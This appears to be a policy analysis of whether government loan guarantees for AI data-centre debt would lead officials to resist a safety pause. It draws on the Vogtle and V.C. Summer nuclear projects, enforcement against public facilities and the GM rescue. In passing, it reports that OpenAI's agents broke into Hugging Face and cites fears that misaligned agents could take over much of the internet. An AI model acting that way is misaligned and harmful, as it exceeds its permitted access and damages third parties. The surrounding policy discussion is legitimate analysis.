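The Vogtle plant in Georgia and the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina are unusually comparable because each was adding two Westinghouse reactors of the same design. Construction began on the first reactor at each site in March 2013 and on the second that November, according to World Nuclear News' *SCE&G withdraws petition to scrap Summer project*. Westinghouse had agreed to build the reactors at a fixed price. When it went bankrupt, the owners lost that protection and had to decide whether to pay for the remaining work themselves.

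| | Vogtle | V.C. Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Georgia Power (45.7%), a cooperative and two public utilities | South Carolina Electric & Gas (55%) and state-owned Santee Cooper (45%) |
| Federal guarantees before the bankruptcy | $8.3 billion | None |
| Federal response | Offered $3.7 billion more in guarantees | Offered a loan but refused a grant |
| Payment from Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba | About $3.7 billion | Up to $2.2 billion |
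| Outcome | Reactors opened in 2023 and 2024 | Owners stopped work on July 31, 2017 |

The Energy Department had guaranteed Vogtle's loans in 2014 and 2015. The money came from the Federal Financing Bank, as it did for the later Crane loan. NIRS (2018), an anti-nuclear group, objected that the owners had paid no credit subsidy fee on these guarantees. A fee of zero implies that the department did not expect to lose money on average.

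The Department of Energy had provided $5.6 billion in loan money for the Vogtle nuclear plant when Westinghouse went bankrupt, and it then stopped paying out more. Six months later, it offered another $3.7 billion in guarantees (*Secretary Perry Announces Conditional Commitment to Support Continued Construction of Vogtle*, 2017). Vogtle's owners and supporters had lobbied for help after the bankruptcy, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2019). The department completed the new guarantees in March 2019, which raised the total to $12 billion. Critics quoted in Power Magazine's *Vogtle Loan Guarantees Praised, Criticized* called this "throwing good money after bad", which is close to what economists mean by a soft budget constraint.

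The department also made it harder for the owners to quit. In August 2018 Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, disclosed another $2.3 billion of costs, which triggered a vote in which owners holding 90% of the project had to agree to continue. Days before the vote, the department wrote to the owners that canceling would have a "profound impact" on the US nuclear industry, according to Utility Dive. It also warned that it would enforce its right to repayment.

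*Decision day arrives for Vogtle expansion* (Swartz and Northey, 2018) reported that the owners might have had to repay the $5.6 billion within five years instead of 25 if they abandoned the project. Average principal payments would have risen from about $220 million a year to $1.1 billion. Officials denied pressuring the owners and said they were protecting taxpayers. But the letters went beyond seeking repayment, which an ordinary lender would also do. They urged the owners to consider jobs and the future of nuclear power, and the extra $3.7 billion was available only if construction continued.

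### Did the guarantees save Vogtle?

The guarantees probably helped, but several facts suggest they were not decisive. The Energy Department offered Summer a loan too, according to remarks by the chief executive of SCANA, South Carolina Electric & Gas's parent, reported in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. He said a loan would not solve the company's problem. SCANA wanted a grant of $1 billion to $3 billion but didn't get one. So federal officials were willing to lend to a struggling nuclear project even when they had no earlier loan to protect. Their support for nuclear power may explain much of what they did for Vogtle.

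The department also had less to lose from a cancellation than the lender in Maskin's model, who gets nothing back from an unfinished project, because Vogtle's owners would still have owed the money if they had stopped. Georgia Power could probably have repaid it, but the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia was in a weaker position because a Florida utility was suing to get out of buying Vogtle's power.

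Georgia's utility regulators also had a large influence. In 2017 Vogtle's owners told them that any of the public power companies could withdraw unless Georgia Power could recover its new costs from customers. The regulators let the project continue, but with financial penalties for Georgia Power if it missed its new deadlines. Georgia Power could spread the cost over far more customers than South Carolina Electric & Gas could, according to the American Nuclear Society's *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction*.

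Georgia Power settled the 2018 vote by agreeing to pay more of the costs above a certain level and to buy future tax credits from the other owners, according to Dobush (2018) in *The Last Nuclear Power Plant Under Construction in the U.S*. Private shareholders therefore took on some of the risk that the public power companies could not afford.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration lists rising costs, delays and falling demand for electricity, along with the bankruptcy, as reasons Summer's owners stopped construction. The reactors would also have missed the deadline for a federal tax credit on nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina*. Congress removed that deadline in February 2018, which helped Vogtle, but Summer's owners had already stopped by then.

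Toshiba's payments do not explain much of the difference between Summer and Vogtle. Toshiba owed Summer's owners up to $2.168 billion whether or not they finished the reactors, so the money gave them no reason to quit. It did make quitting more affordable, and they stopped work four days after Toshiba agreed to the amount. Vogtle's owners received more, and Newnan CEO's *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Toshiba Agreement to Deliver $3.2B* (2017) reported that Toshiba would pay all of it by mid-December 2017. The money reduced their cost of continuing, although the final bill exceeded $30 billion.

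Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, was the first to decide to suspend construction at the Summer nuclear project, and its private partner followed, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear construction project to be abandoned*. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the claim that public money keeps projects alive. Santee Cooper had paid for 45% of the work, but it could not borrow as easily as the federal government, and its customers would have had to cover the extra cost.

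South Carolina Electric & Gas planned to recover $4.9 billion of abandonment costs from customers over 60 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *US utilities pull out of VC Summer project*. It withdrew the request in August 2017. A former SCANA executive later pleaded guilty to fraud conspiracy over the project. Maskin's assumption that developers know more than the people paying them was realistic in this case.

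Vogtle shows that a government lender may offer more money and discourage owners from stopping when costs rise. It doesn't show that the lender would resist a halt for safety reasons, since no one wanted to cancel the project over safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactor safety and held none of the loans, increased its oversight of Vogtle in 2021 after inspectors found problems with the separation of safety cables. The federal guarantees did not prevent that, but the commission did not order a long shutdown, which would have seriously tested its independence.

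### How regulators treat publicly owned facilities

A larger body of evidence comes from pollution and drinking water rules, which apply to both public and private facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how often each type of facility broke the rules and how often regulators punished it.

The Clean Air Act analysis used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water Act analysis used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, and governments owned 89% of them. The analyses adjusted for size, earlier violations, local incomes and other factors, and for differences between states and years.

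| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any clean air rule in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failing to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
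| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of the differences look larger as percentages than they are in absolute terms. In an average year, 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke a clean air rule and 5% had a serious or persistent violation. Public ownership raised each figure by about one percentage point.

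The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public facilities is weaker than the evidence on violations. Of the three enforcement results, only the one on fines is clearly distinguishable from chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the drinking water result still counts because they had data on almost every large utility. But even with all the records, chance could have affected which utilities faced formal action in those years.

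They explain both patterns through politics. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while the manager of a city utility may need elected officials to approve a price increase. Regulators also have less power over public facilities. A fine on a city's water utility takes money from the residents regulators are trying to protect, and regulators can't realistically threaten to close the utility.

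Government agencies can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam. Konisky and Teodoro cite this as an example of political help that a private company would find harder to get.

One reason for caution is that public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the data do not capture, such as the condition of their equipment. Across all facilities covered by federal air pollution reporting, public ones still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro reply that its own results contain several differences. Konisky also warned against simplistic conclusions,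 according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

This study is more relevant to a safety pause than the nuclear cases are, because it examines whether governments enforce safety rules when doing so costs another part of government money. It provides some support for the worry that public ownership weakens enforcement. However, it doesn't cover loan guarantees, where a private company still runs the facility. It also provides little evidence about federal ownership, since the federal government owned only 15 of the 346 public power plants. Most belonged to cities and other local governments.

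### The 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler

The federal government became a much larger investor in the car industry than it had been in nuclear power. In December 2008, President George W. Bush's administration agreed to lend $13.4 billion to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler, on the condition that the companies produce plans showing they could survive. In March 2009, President Barack Obama's administration rejected both plans and asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign, and he did.

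Both companies then went through bankruptcy. The Treasury provided about $30 billion of bankruptcy financing to GM, ended up with 61% of the new GM, and later sold its shares (Nygaard 2022, *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module B*).

The government kept GM and Chrysler operating but made them much smaller. GM announced it would close or idle 14 plants, and it ended its Pontiac, Saturn and Hummer brands. Chrysler dropped 789 dealers. GM's old shareholders lost their entire investment. Its bondholders, who were owed about $27 billion, received 10% of the new company and the right to buy more shares. Chrysler's secured lenders, who would normally be among the first creditors repaid, got $2 billion of the $6.9 billion they were owed.

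In Kornai's terms, the companies had soft budget constraints because the government paid to keep them operating, but their managers and creditors faced much harder constraints. A government that finances a company can therefore demand painful changes while still protecting most of the business.

Politics softened some of those demands. GM owed about $20 billion to a health fund for retired union members, less than it owed bondholders, but the fund received 17.5% of the new company, preferred shares, and a promise of $2.5 billion in cash. Critics saw this as a favor to a Democratic ally. Supporters said GM needed the union's cooperation to keep making cars. In December 2009, Congress also gave a right to arbitration to dealers whose contracts the companies had ended, and GM offered to take back more than 600 of them.

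The government could be tough partly because it had not guaranteed the companies' old debts. With a full guarantee, the Treasury would have borne the $4.9 billion that Chrysler's secured lenders lost. The Treasury also had great bargaining power because hardly any private lender would finance a large carmaker during the financial crisis. The auto rescue is therefore better evidence of what a government can do as a new investor than of what it would do as a guarantor.

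The US government was also willing to sell at a loss. The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it put into the company. It could have kept the shares in the hope of a higher price, but the Obama administration wanted to end the government's ownership of a carmaker.

These closures and losses were meant to make the companies profitable again, so they served the government's financial interest as an investor. A safety pause could instead require the government to accept lower profits to prevent harm.

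### A safety defect under federal ownership

In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the company began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while someone was driving. This could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths.

Critics of the GM rescue asked whether federal safety regulators had been lenient with the company while taxpayers owned part of it. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reported that Peter Flaherty of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative watchdog group, urged a House committee to investigate.

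The committee's staff found that the safety agency had enough information in 2007 to identify a possible defect, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The government owned no GM shares then, so ownership cannot explain that first failure. The staff blamed the agency for failing to connect the airbag problems with the ignition switch, even after its own crash investigators reported a link.

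The agency reviewed the airbag problem again in 2010, when the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder, and again did not open a formal investigation. This is consistent with the critics' suspicion, but the agency may also have declined because it had misunderstood the defect three years earlier and GM had not told regulators what some of its engineers knew. No public evidence shows that the Treasury asked the agency to hold back or that agency officials considered the government's shares in their decision.

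## Whether public guarantees would make governments resist a pause

A government that had guaranteed AI debt would have a financial reason to oppose a long pause, but a much weaker reason to oppose a short one. This is mostly inference, because the US government has never guaranteed a frontier lab's debt and then had to decide whether the lab should stop training. Evidence from outside AI is mixed. Federal officials discouraged the owners of the Vogtle nuclear project from abandoning it, but the Treasury pushed GM to close factories.

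### The argument, step by step

The argument has four steps, and different people have made the case for each.

1. A pause can cost a lab revenue or delay its growth. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and replies that Anthropic has done this only some of the time.
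2. If revenue comes late, the lab is more likely to miss its payments. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, warns that credit backstops look like insurance only until that happens.
3. The guarantor then has to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that a government may end up paying even without a contract, because it can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.
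4. The government would therefore rather see AI companies keep spending. Leicht comes close to this when he writes that OpenAI gains from growing big enough to make it costly for the government to withdraw its support. Senator Warren worried that federal shareholdings would make regulators go easy on AI companies.

No published source appears to combine all four steps and apply them to a safety pause. Brinsa writes about a private guarantor, Leicht about a bailout and Warren about shares.

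The first three steps are fairly safe assumptions, although the size of the loss is uncertain. The fourth is weaker because a government is also responsible for public safety, and an AI disaster could cost it far more than a default.

### Charity hazard

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, uses the term "charity hazard" for the moral hazard that comes from expecting government help after a disaster.

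Trout thinks two conditions must hold for charity hazard to affect frontier AI. A possible disaster must be big enough to trigger an emergency response, and people must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up. He considers the first condition met as long as experts can't rule out dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks. He finds the second more plausible every year because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical.

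Trout counts bailouts of bankrupt companies as charity, along with emergency services, relief for victims, and favorable loans or contracts that help an industry recover. Cheap federal credit for data centers after an accident would therefore qualify. However, he found little charity after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the government seems to have recovered its costs from the companies responsible.

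A loan guarantee might make the government less strict with a lab that charity hazard has made less careful. The combination would be worse than either effect alone, because the lab would have less reason to choose a pause and the government would have less reason to order one.

But Trout points out that a disaster could also turn the public against AI and lead to harsh regulation. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. The more likely such a backlash is, the less a lab can count on a rescue.

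### What a pause could cost the government

Suppose AI companies owe $100 billion, the government has guaranteed 80% of it, and in a default lenders would recover 40% of the debt. The total loss from a default would be $60 billion, of which the government would bear 80%, or $48 billion. If a six-month pause raised the chance of default by 10 percentage points, the expected cost to the government would rise by $4.8 billion.

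The government could instead pay the companies' interest during the pause. At 7% a year, six months of interest on $100 billion is $3.5 billion. The table also covers a shorter and a longer pause. The increases in the chance of default are invented for illustration.

| Length of pause | Increase in the chance of default | Government's expected loss | Cost of paying the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
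| Six weeks | 1 point | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Six months | 10 points | $4.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Two years | 40 points | $19.2 billion | $14 billion |

In the six-week pause, the government would do best to wait and pay nothing. In the six-month pause, paying the interest would save money if it prevented at least 7.3 of the 10 extra percentage points of default risk. It might well do so if the companies' only problem were a temporary shortage of cash. Paying the interest would be much less likely to work in a two-year pause, because the chips would lose value and customters might leave, so the government could spend the $14 billion and still face a default.

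Budget rules could also make the cheaper option harder to choose. Standing authority would cover the government's losses in a default, but the agency might need Congress to approve the interest payments, which would cost less.

How much public guarantees matter depends largely on how long a pause needs to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wants labs to slow down without halting training, so gaining that time would not necessarily require a two-year pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Public guarantees could be a serious obstacle if Lifland is right,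 but they matter much less if a few months are enough.

The table also leaves out the benefits of a pause. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a six-month pause lowered the chance of a $300 billion accident by 1.6 percentage points, it would prevent $4.8 billion of expected damage, which equals what the pause would cost the government in the example.

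A pause could even save a government money on the loans it guarantees. A serious accident might drive customers away or lead regulators to shut models down, and the borrowers could then default anyway. If such an accident would certainly cause a default, a pause that made it 10 percentage points less likely would save the government as much on its guarantee as the pause cost.

Officials might still weigh the cost of the pause more heavily than the risk of an accident. A default could happen while they are in office, and everyone would know which decision had caused it, while an accident might never happen or might come years later under someone else. Trout cites research showing that company managers neglect rare disasters for similar reasons, and politicians who expect to serve only a few years could easily do the same.

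### A pause the lab chooses and a pause the government orders

A lab doesn't need the government's permission to pause. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also slowed down temporarily before its longer delay in November.

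A government that disliked such a pause could still discourage it by threatening to enforce its right to repayment, as the Energy Department did with Vogtle's owners, or by hinting that the lab would get no more federal credit.

The guarantee would also affect whether the lab could afford to pause. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center, a guarantee cut the yearly interest bill from $540 million to $400 million, which would make a pause easier. But if the lab built two data centers instead of one because credit was cheaper, it would owe $800 million a year in interest, and a pause would be harder to afford.

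A government that orders a pause is in a more awkward position, because its decision could cause the default it has promised to cover. The lab might also claim that the order excuses it from paying rent, since many contracts treat government orders as force majeure. Oracle invoked a force majeure clause to delay a debt payment in September 2026.

The US government's June 2026 export controls kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). That was costlier than a training pause, but Anthropic still made an operating profit that quarter, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. The episode shows that Washington will sometimes interrupt a leading lab's sales, but not how it would behave as a guarantor, because officials had no guaranteed debt at stake.

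The number of labs that pause also matters. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to its competitors, but those competitors could rent the data centers it no longer needs. Amodei argues that if all labs pause, none has to give up a commercial advantage. A government that had guaranteed debt across the industry might still prefer that only one lab pause, because an industry-wide pause could reduce demand for new data centers everywhere at once and would leave fewer companies to take over unwanted space.

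Competition already makes a single lab less likely to pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government, which would also be the guarantor of AI infrastructure debt under a backstop, to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

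### Can a lab stop training and keep selling?

The first step of the argument is weaker if a lab can keep earning money during a pause. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's existing models would remain available.

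Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from teams that build its models to safety and security work. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

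Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of South Korea's iNews24 reported that the rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to $1.42 trillion.

The rise in the share price does not show that investors like pauses. Jeong notes that some investors were probably looking for a bargain, since the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Reuters also reported that day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a new kind of encryption, which may have impressed investors. Other technology shares rose too, including Alphabet's, which gained 7.4%.

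The delay was also short, at six weeks. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

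A longer delay could do more financial damage even if sales held steady, because Anthropic's plans depend on growth. Fortune reported that the company's November securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, those payments would be about $90 billion a year, more than the company's total sales at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

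The real schedule is unlikely to be so even, and Anthropic may be able to cancel or resell some of the capacity. It could also sell shares, as it did in November, when its stock market debut raised $81 billion. Still, lenders to a fast-growing lab are counting on future sales. A training pause protects the revenue from existing models, but it may delay the revenue meant to pay for the next round of data centers.

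### Google as a private guarantor

Google's position is in some ways like that of a government guarantor. Anthropic has agreed to pay the developer TeraWulf about $19 billion to lease three data center buildings in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years. In November 2026 Google agreed to back that rent so that TeraWulf could borrow against it, according to Brinsa, who draws on TeraWulf's securities filings.

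Anthropic will start paying rent in stages from late 2027, so a six-week delay in 2026 would cost Google nothing on these leases. A long pause that left Anthropic short of cash in 2028 could cost Google roughly $950 million a year.

Google's other interests conflict, however. It owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with AI chips, so it benefits when Anthropic grows. But it also sells competing models, so a pause at Anthropic could bring Google more customers.

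Google's own chips are also part of the deal. For the first six years of coverage, Google can't drop its support for a lease as long as its chips in the building can draw at least half of the power reserved for Anthropic's equipment. If Anthropic left, Google would be a natural user of the space, so it has less to fear from a default than the government in the example above, which would have to sell the building. Altman's idea of a public reserve of computing power could put a government in a position more like Google's.

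Nvidia, which guarantees OpenAI's leases, is a less encouraging comparison. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed slowing down, according to Parekh. His position fits the argument that guarantors would resist a pause, but Nvidia also sells most of the chips AI companies buy, and they would buy fewer in a slowdown. Those sales probably matter much more to Nvidia than the guarantees.

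### Governments already depend on AI growth

The government can want AI spending to continue even if it has guaranteed no AI debt. Washington had not guaranteed any lab's debt when Sacks wrote in November 2025 that the country could not afford to "go backwards". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

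If a long pause caused a slump that reduced US output by 1%, or about $300 billion a year, the Treasury would lose around $51 billion a year, since federal taxes take roughly 17% of output. That is slightly more than the $48 billion it would lose if all the debt in the earlier example defaulted. A guarantee of that size would therefore add a lot to the interest the government already has in AI spending.

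An agency that had guaranteed the debt might fight a pause harder than the Treasury would over a vague forecast of slower growth. The guarantee is a contract for a known amount, and the agency would have to explain the loss to Congress. Lost tax revenue is spread across the whole budget, and economists would argue about how much of it the pause had caused.

Leicht explains how an AI company can benefit from this dependence without getting a bailout. If OpenAI seems too big to fail, it can warn politicians that withdrawing support would crash the stock market, endanger its business partners and leave the government to cover the costs. The same impression reassures investors and foreign governments considering a deal with OpenAI. Each new deal gives someone else a reason to lobby for the company.

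Leicht's essay is about subsidies and permits, but a lab could use the same warnings to argue against a mandatory pause. If the government had formally guaranteed the debt, the warning that the public would have to pay would be literally true.

He also gives three reasons to doubt that the government would rescue OpenAI, and they matter for a pause too:

- Governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, and OpenAI has few employees, most of them in California. The carmakers employed far more people in politically important Michigan. The government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, but a collapse in AI demand would make AI look less strategic.
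- Other companies could take over OpenAI's data centers and hire its staff, so much of what it had built would remain useful.
- AI is unpopular, and politicians in both parties could win votes by opposing a rescue.

AI's unpopularity is the best reason to expect a government to accept a pause despite its financial interests, since voters might welcome one. The possibility of reusing data centers is less reassuring for a guarantor. A data center can keep running under a new owner who paid only 40% of what lenders were owed, leaving the guarantor to cover most of the difference.

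### Lenders would have less reason to object

A guarantee would make a pause cheaper for lenders. Here is how the loss from the six-month pause in the earlier example would divide.

| | No guarantee | 80% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' loss in a default | $60 billion | $12 billion |
| Lenders' expected cost of the pause | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Government's loss in a default | none | $48 billion |
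| Government's expected cost of the pause | none | $4.8 billion |

The total cost is the same, but the guarantee moves most of it from lenders to the government. This could help a lab that wants to pause voluntarily, because lenders would have much less reason to refuse to renew its loans or to insist beforehand on contract terms that penalize missed development deadlines.

Using a guarantee to shift risk from lenders to the government would probably be a bad trade if a regulator had to order the pause. Lenders can lobby against an order but can't veto it, while the government can decide not to issue one. Shareholders would object with or without the guarantee, because it doesn't protect them.

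### Attaching safety conditions to public credit

A government could ask for safety measures in return for its guarantee. Federal loans already carry conditions that have little to do with repayment, such as the wage rules in the Crane nuclear loan. The closest proposals for AI, however, deal with disaster insurance rather than debt.

Trout and colleagues argue that the government already bears some of the risk of an AI disaster or a market crash, so it might as well get something in return. If it promised in advance to cover the largest losses from a catastrophe, it could require the labs to adopt security measures, be more open and make regular payments. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers US nuclear accidents in three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together pays up to about $13 billion more, and the government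 covers the rest.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a more detailed plan. Developers of models above a certain size would have to buy disaster coverage from the government and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on how dangerous experts judged the run to be, and the money could help fund safety research.

This would reward caution, unlike an ordinary loan guarantee. A lab that postponed a risky training run would also postpone the fee, and it might pay less later if it had made the model safer in the meantime. The fee for a loan guarantee depends on the chance of default, so a lab that promised to pause whenever its models became dangerous might look like a riskier borrower and have to pay more.

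The right price is hard to set. The government based its old nuclear fees on a plant's power output, so operators could not pay less by running their plants more safely. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them for answers that are more common than other respondents expected. In theory this encourages honesty, but Trout acknowledges it needs more testing. Developers would also have a reason to understate the danger, though he suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

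Conditions on a loan guarantee would be hard to enforce after the money had been lent. If a lab broke its safety promises, the government could threaten to cancel the guarantee, but that would punish the lenders, who had done nothing wrong. Lenders would anticipate this and charge more from the start, which would defeat the guarantee's purpose of making borrowing cheaper. The government would do better to release the money in stages and hold back the next stage until the lab complied, or to fine the lab's owners. Holding back money could leave a half-built data center without funds, so officials might hesitate to do it.

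A general law would avoid that problem, because it would apply whether or not a lab had public credit. Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had also improved. But a government that had guaranteed the labs' debt would still have a financial reason to set those levels too high or enforce them weakly.

### Paying a lab to pause

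No published proposal appears to compensate a lab for its losses during a safety pause, or to make pausing a condition of a loan guarantee. The example above suggests that compensation could be worth considering. The guarantee could specify from the start that if a safety regulator ordered a pause, the government would lend the borrower enough to cover its interest for up to six months, and lenders could not declare a default. Congress could provide the money in advance so that officials would not need a vote during an emergency.

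A lab running out of cash might claim to have found a safety problem so that it could draw on a public guarantee. Someone outside the company would have to confirm that the pause was necessary and that the lab had stopped training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just occasional decisions to slow down. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and they could use it to check whether the company had stopped training.

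Paying interest would also protect lenders who knowingly made a risky loan, and voters may not like public money going to AI companies that have stopped work because their product is dangerous. Lending the money would be easier to defend than giving it, since the lab would have to repay it once training resumed.

Having a different agency from the one that made the guarantee decide on a pause would also help. The Energy Department, for example, held Vogtle's loans but did not regulate its safety. An AI regulator with its own budget and staff would have less reason to worry about a default. Konisky and Teodoro's evidence on pollution fines suggests this might not be enough. The president would probably also appoint the heads of both agencies, and could pressure one to protect the other.
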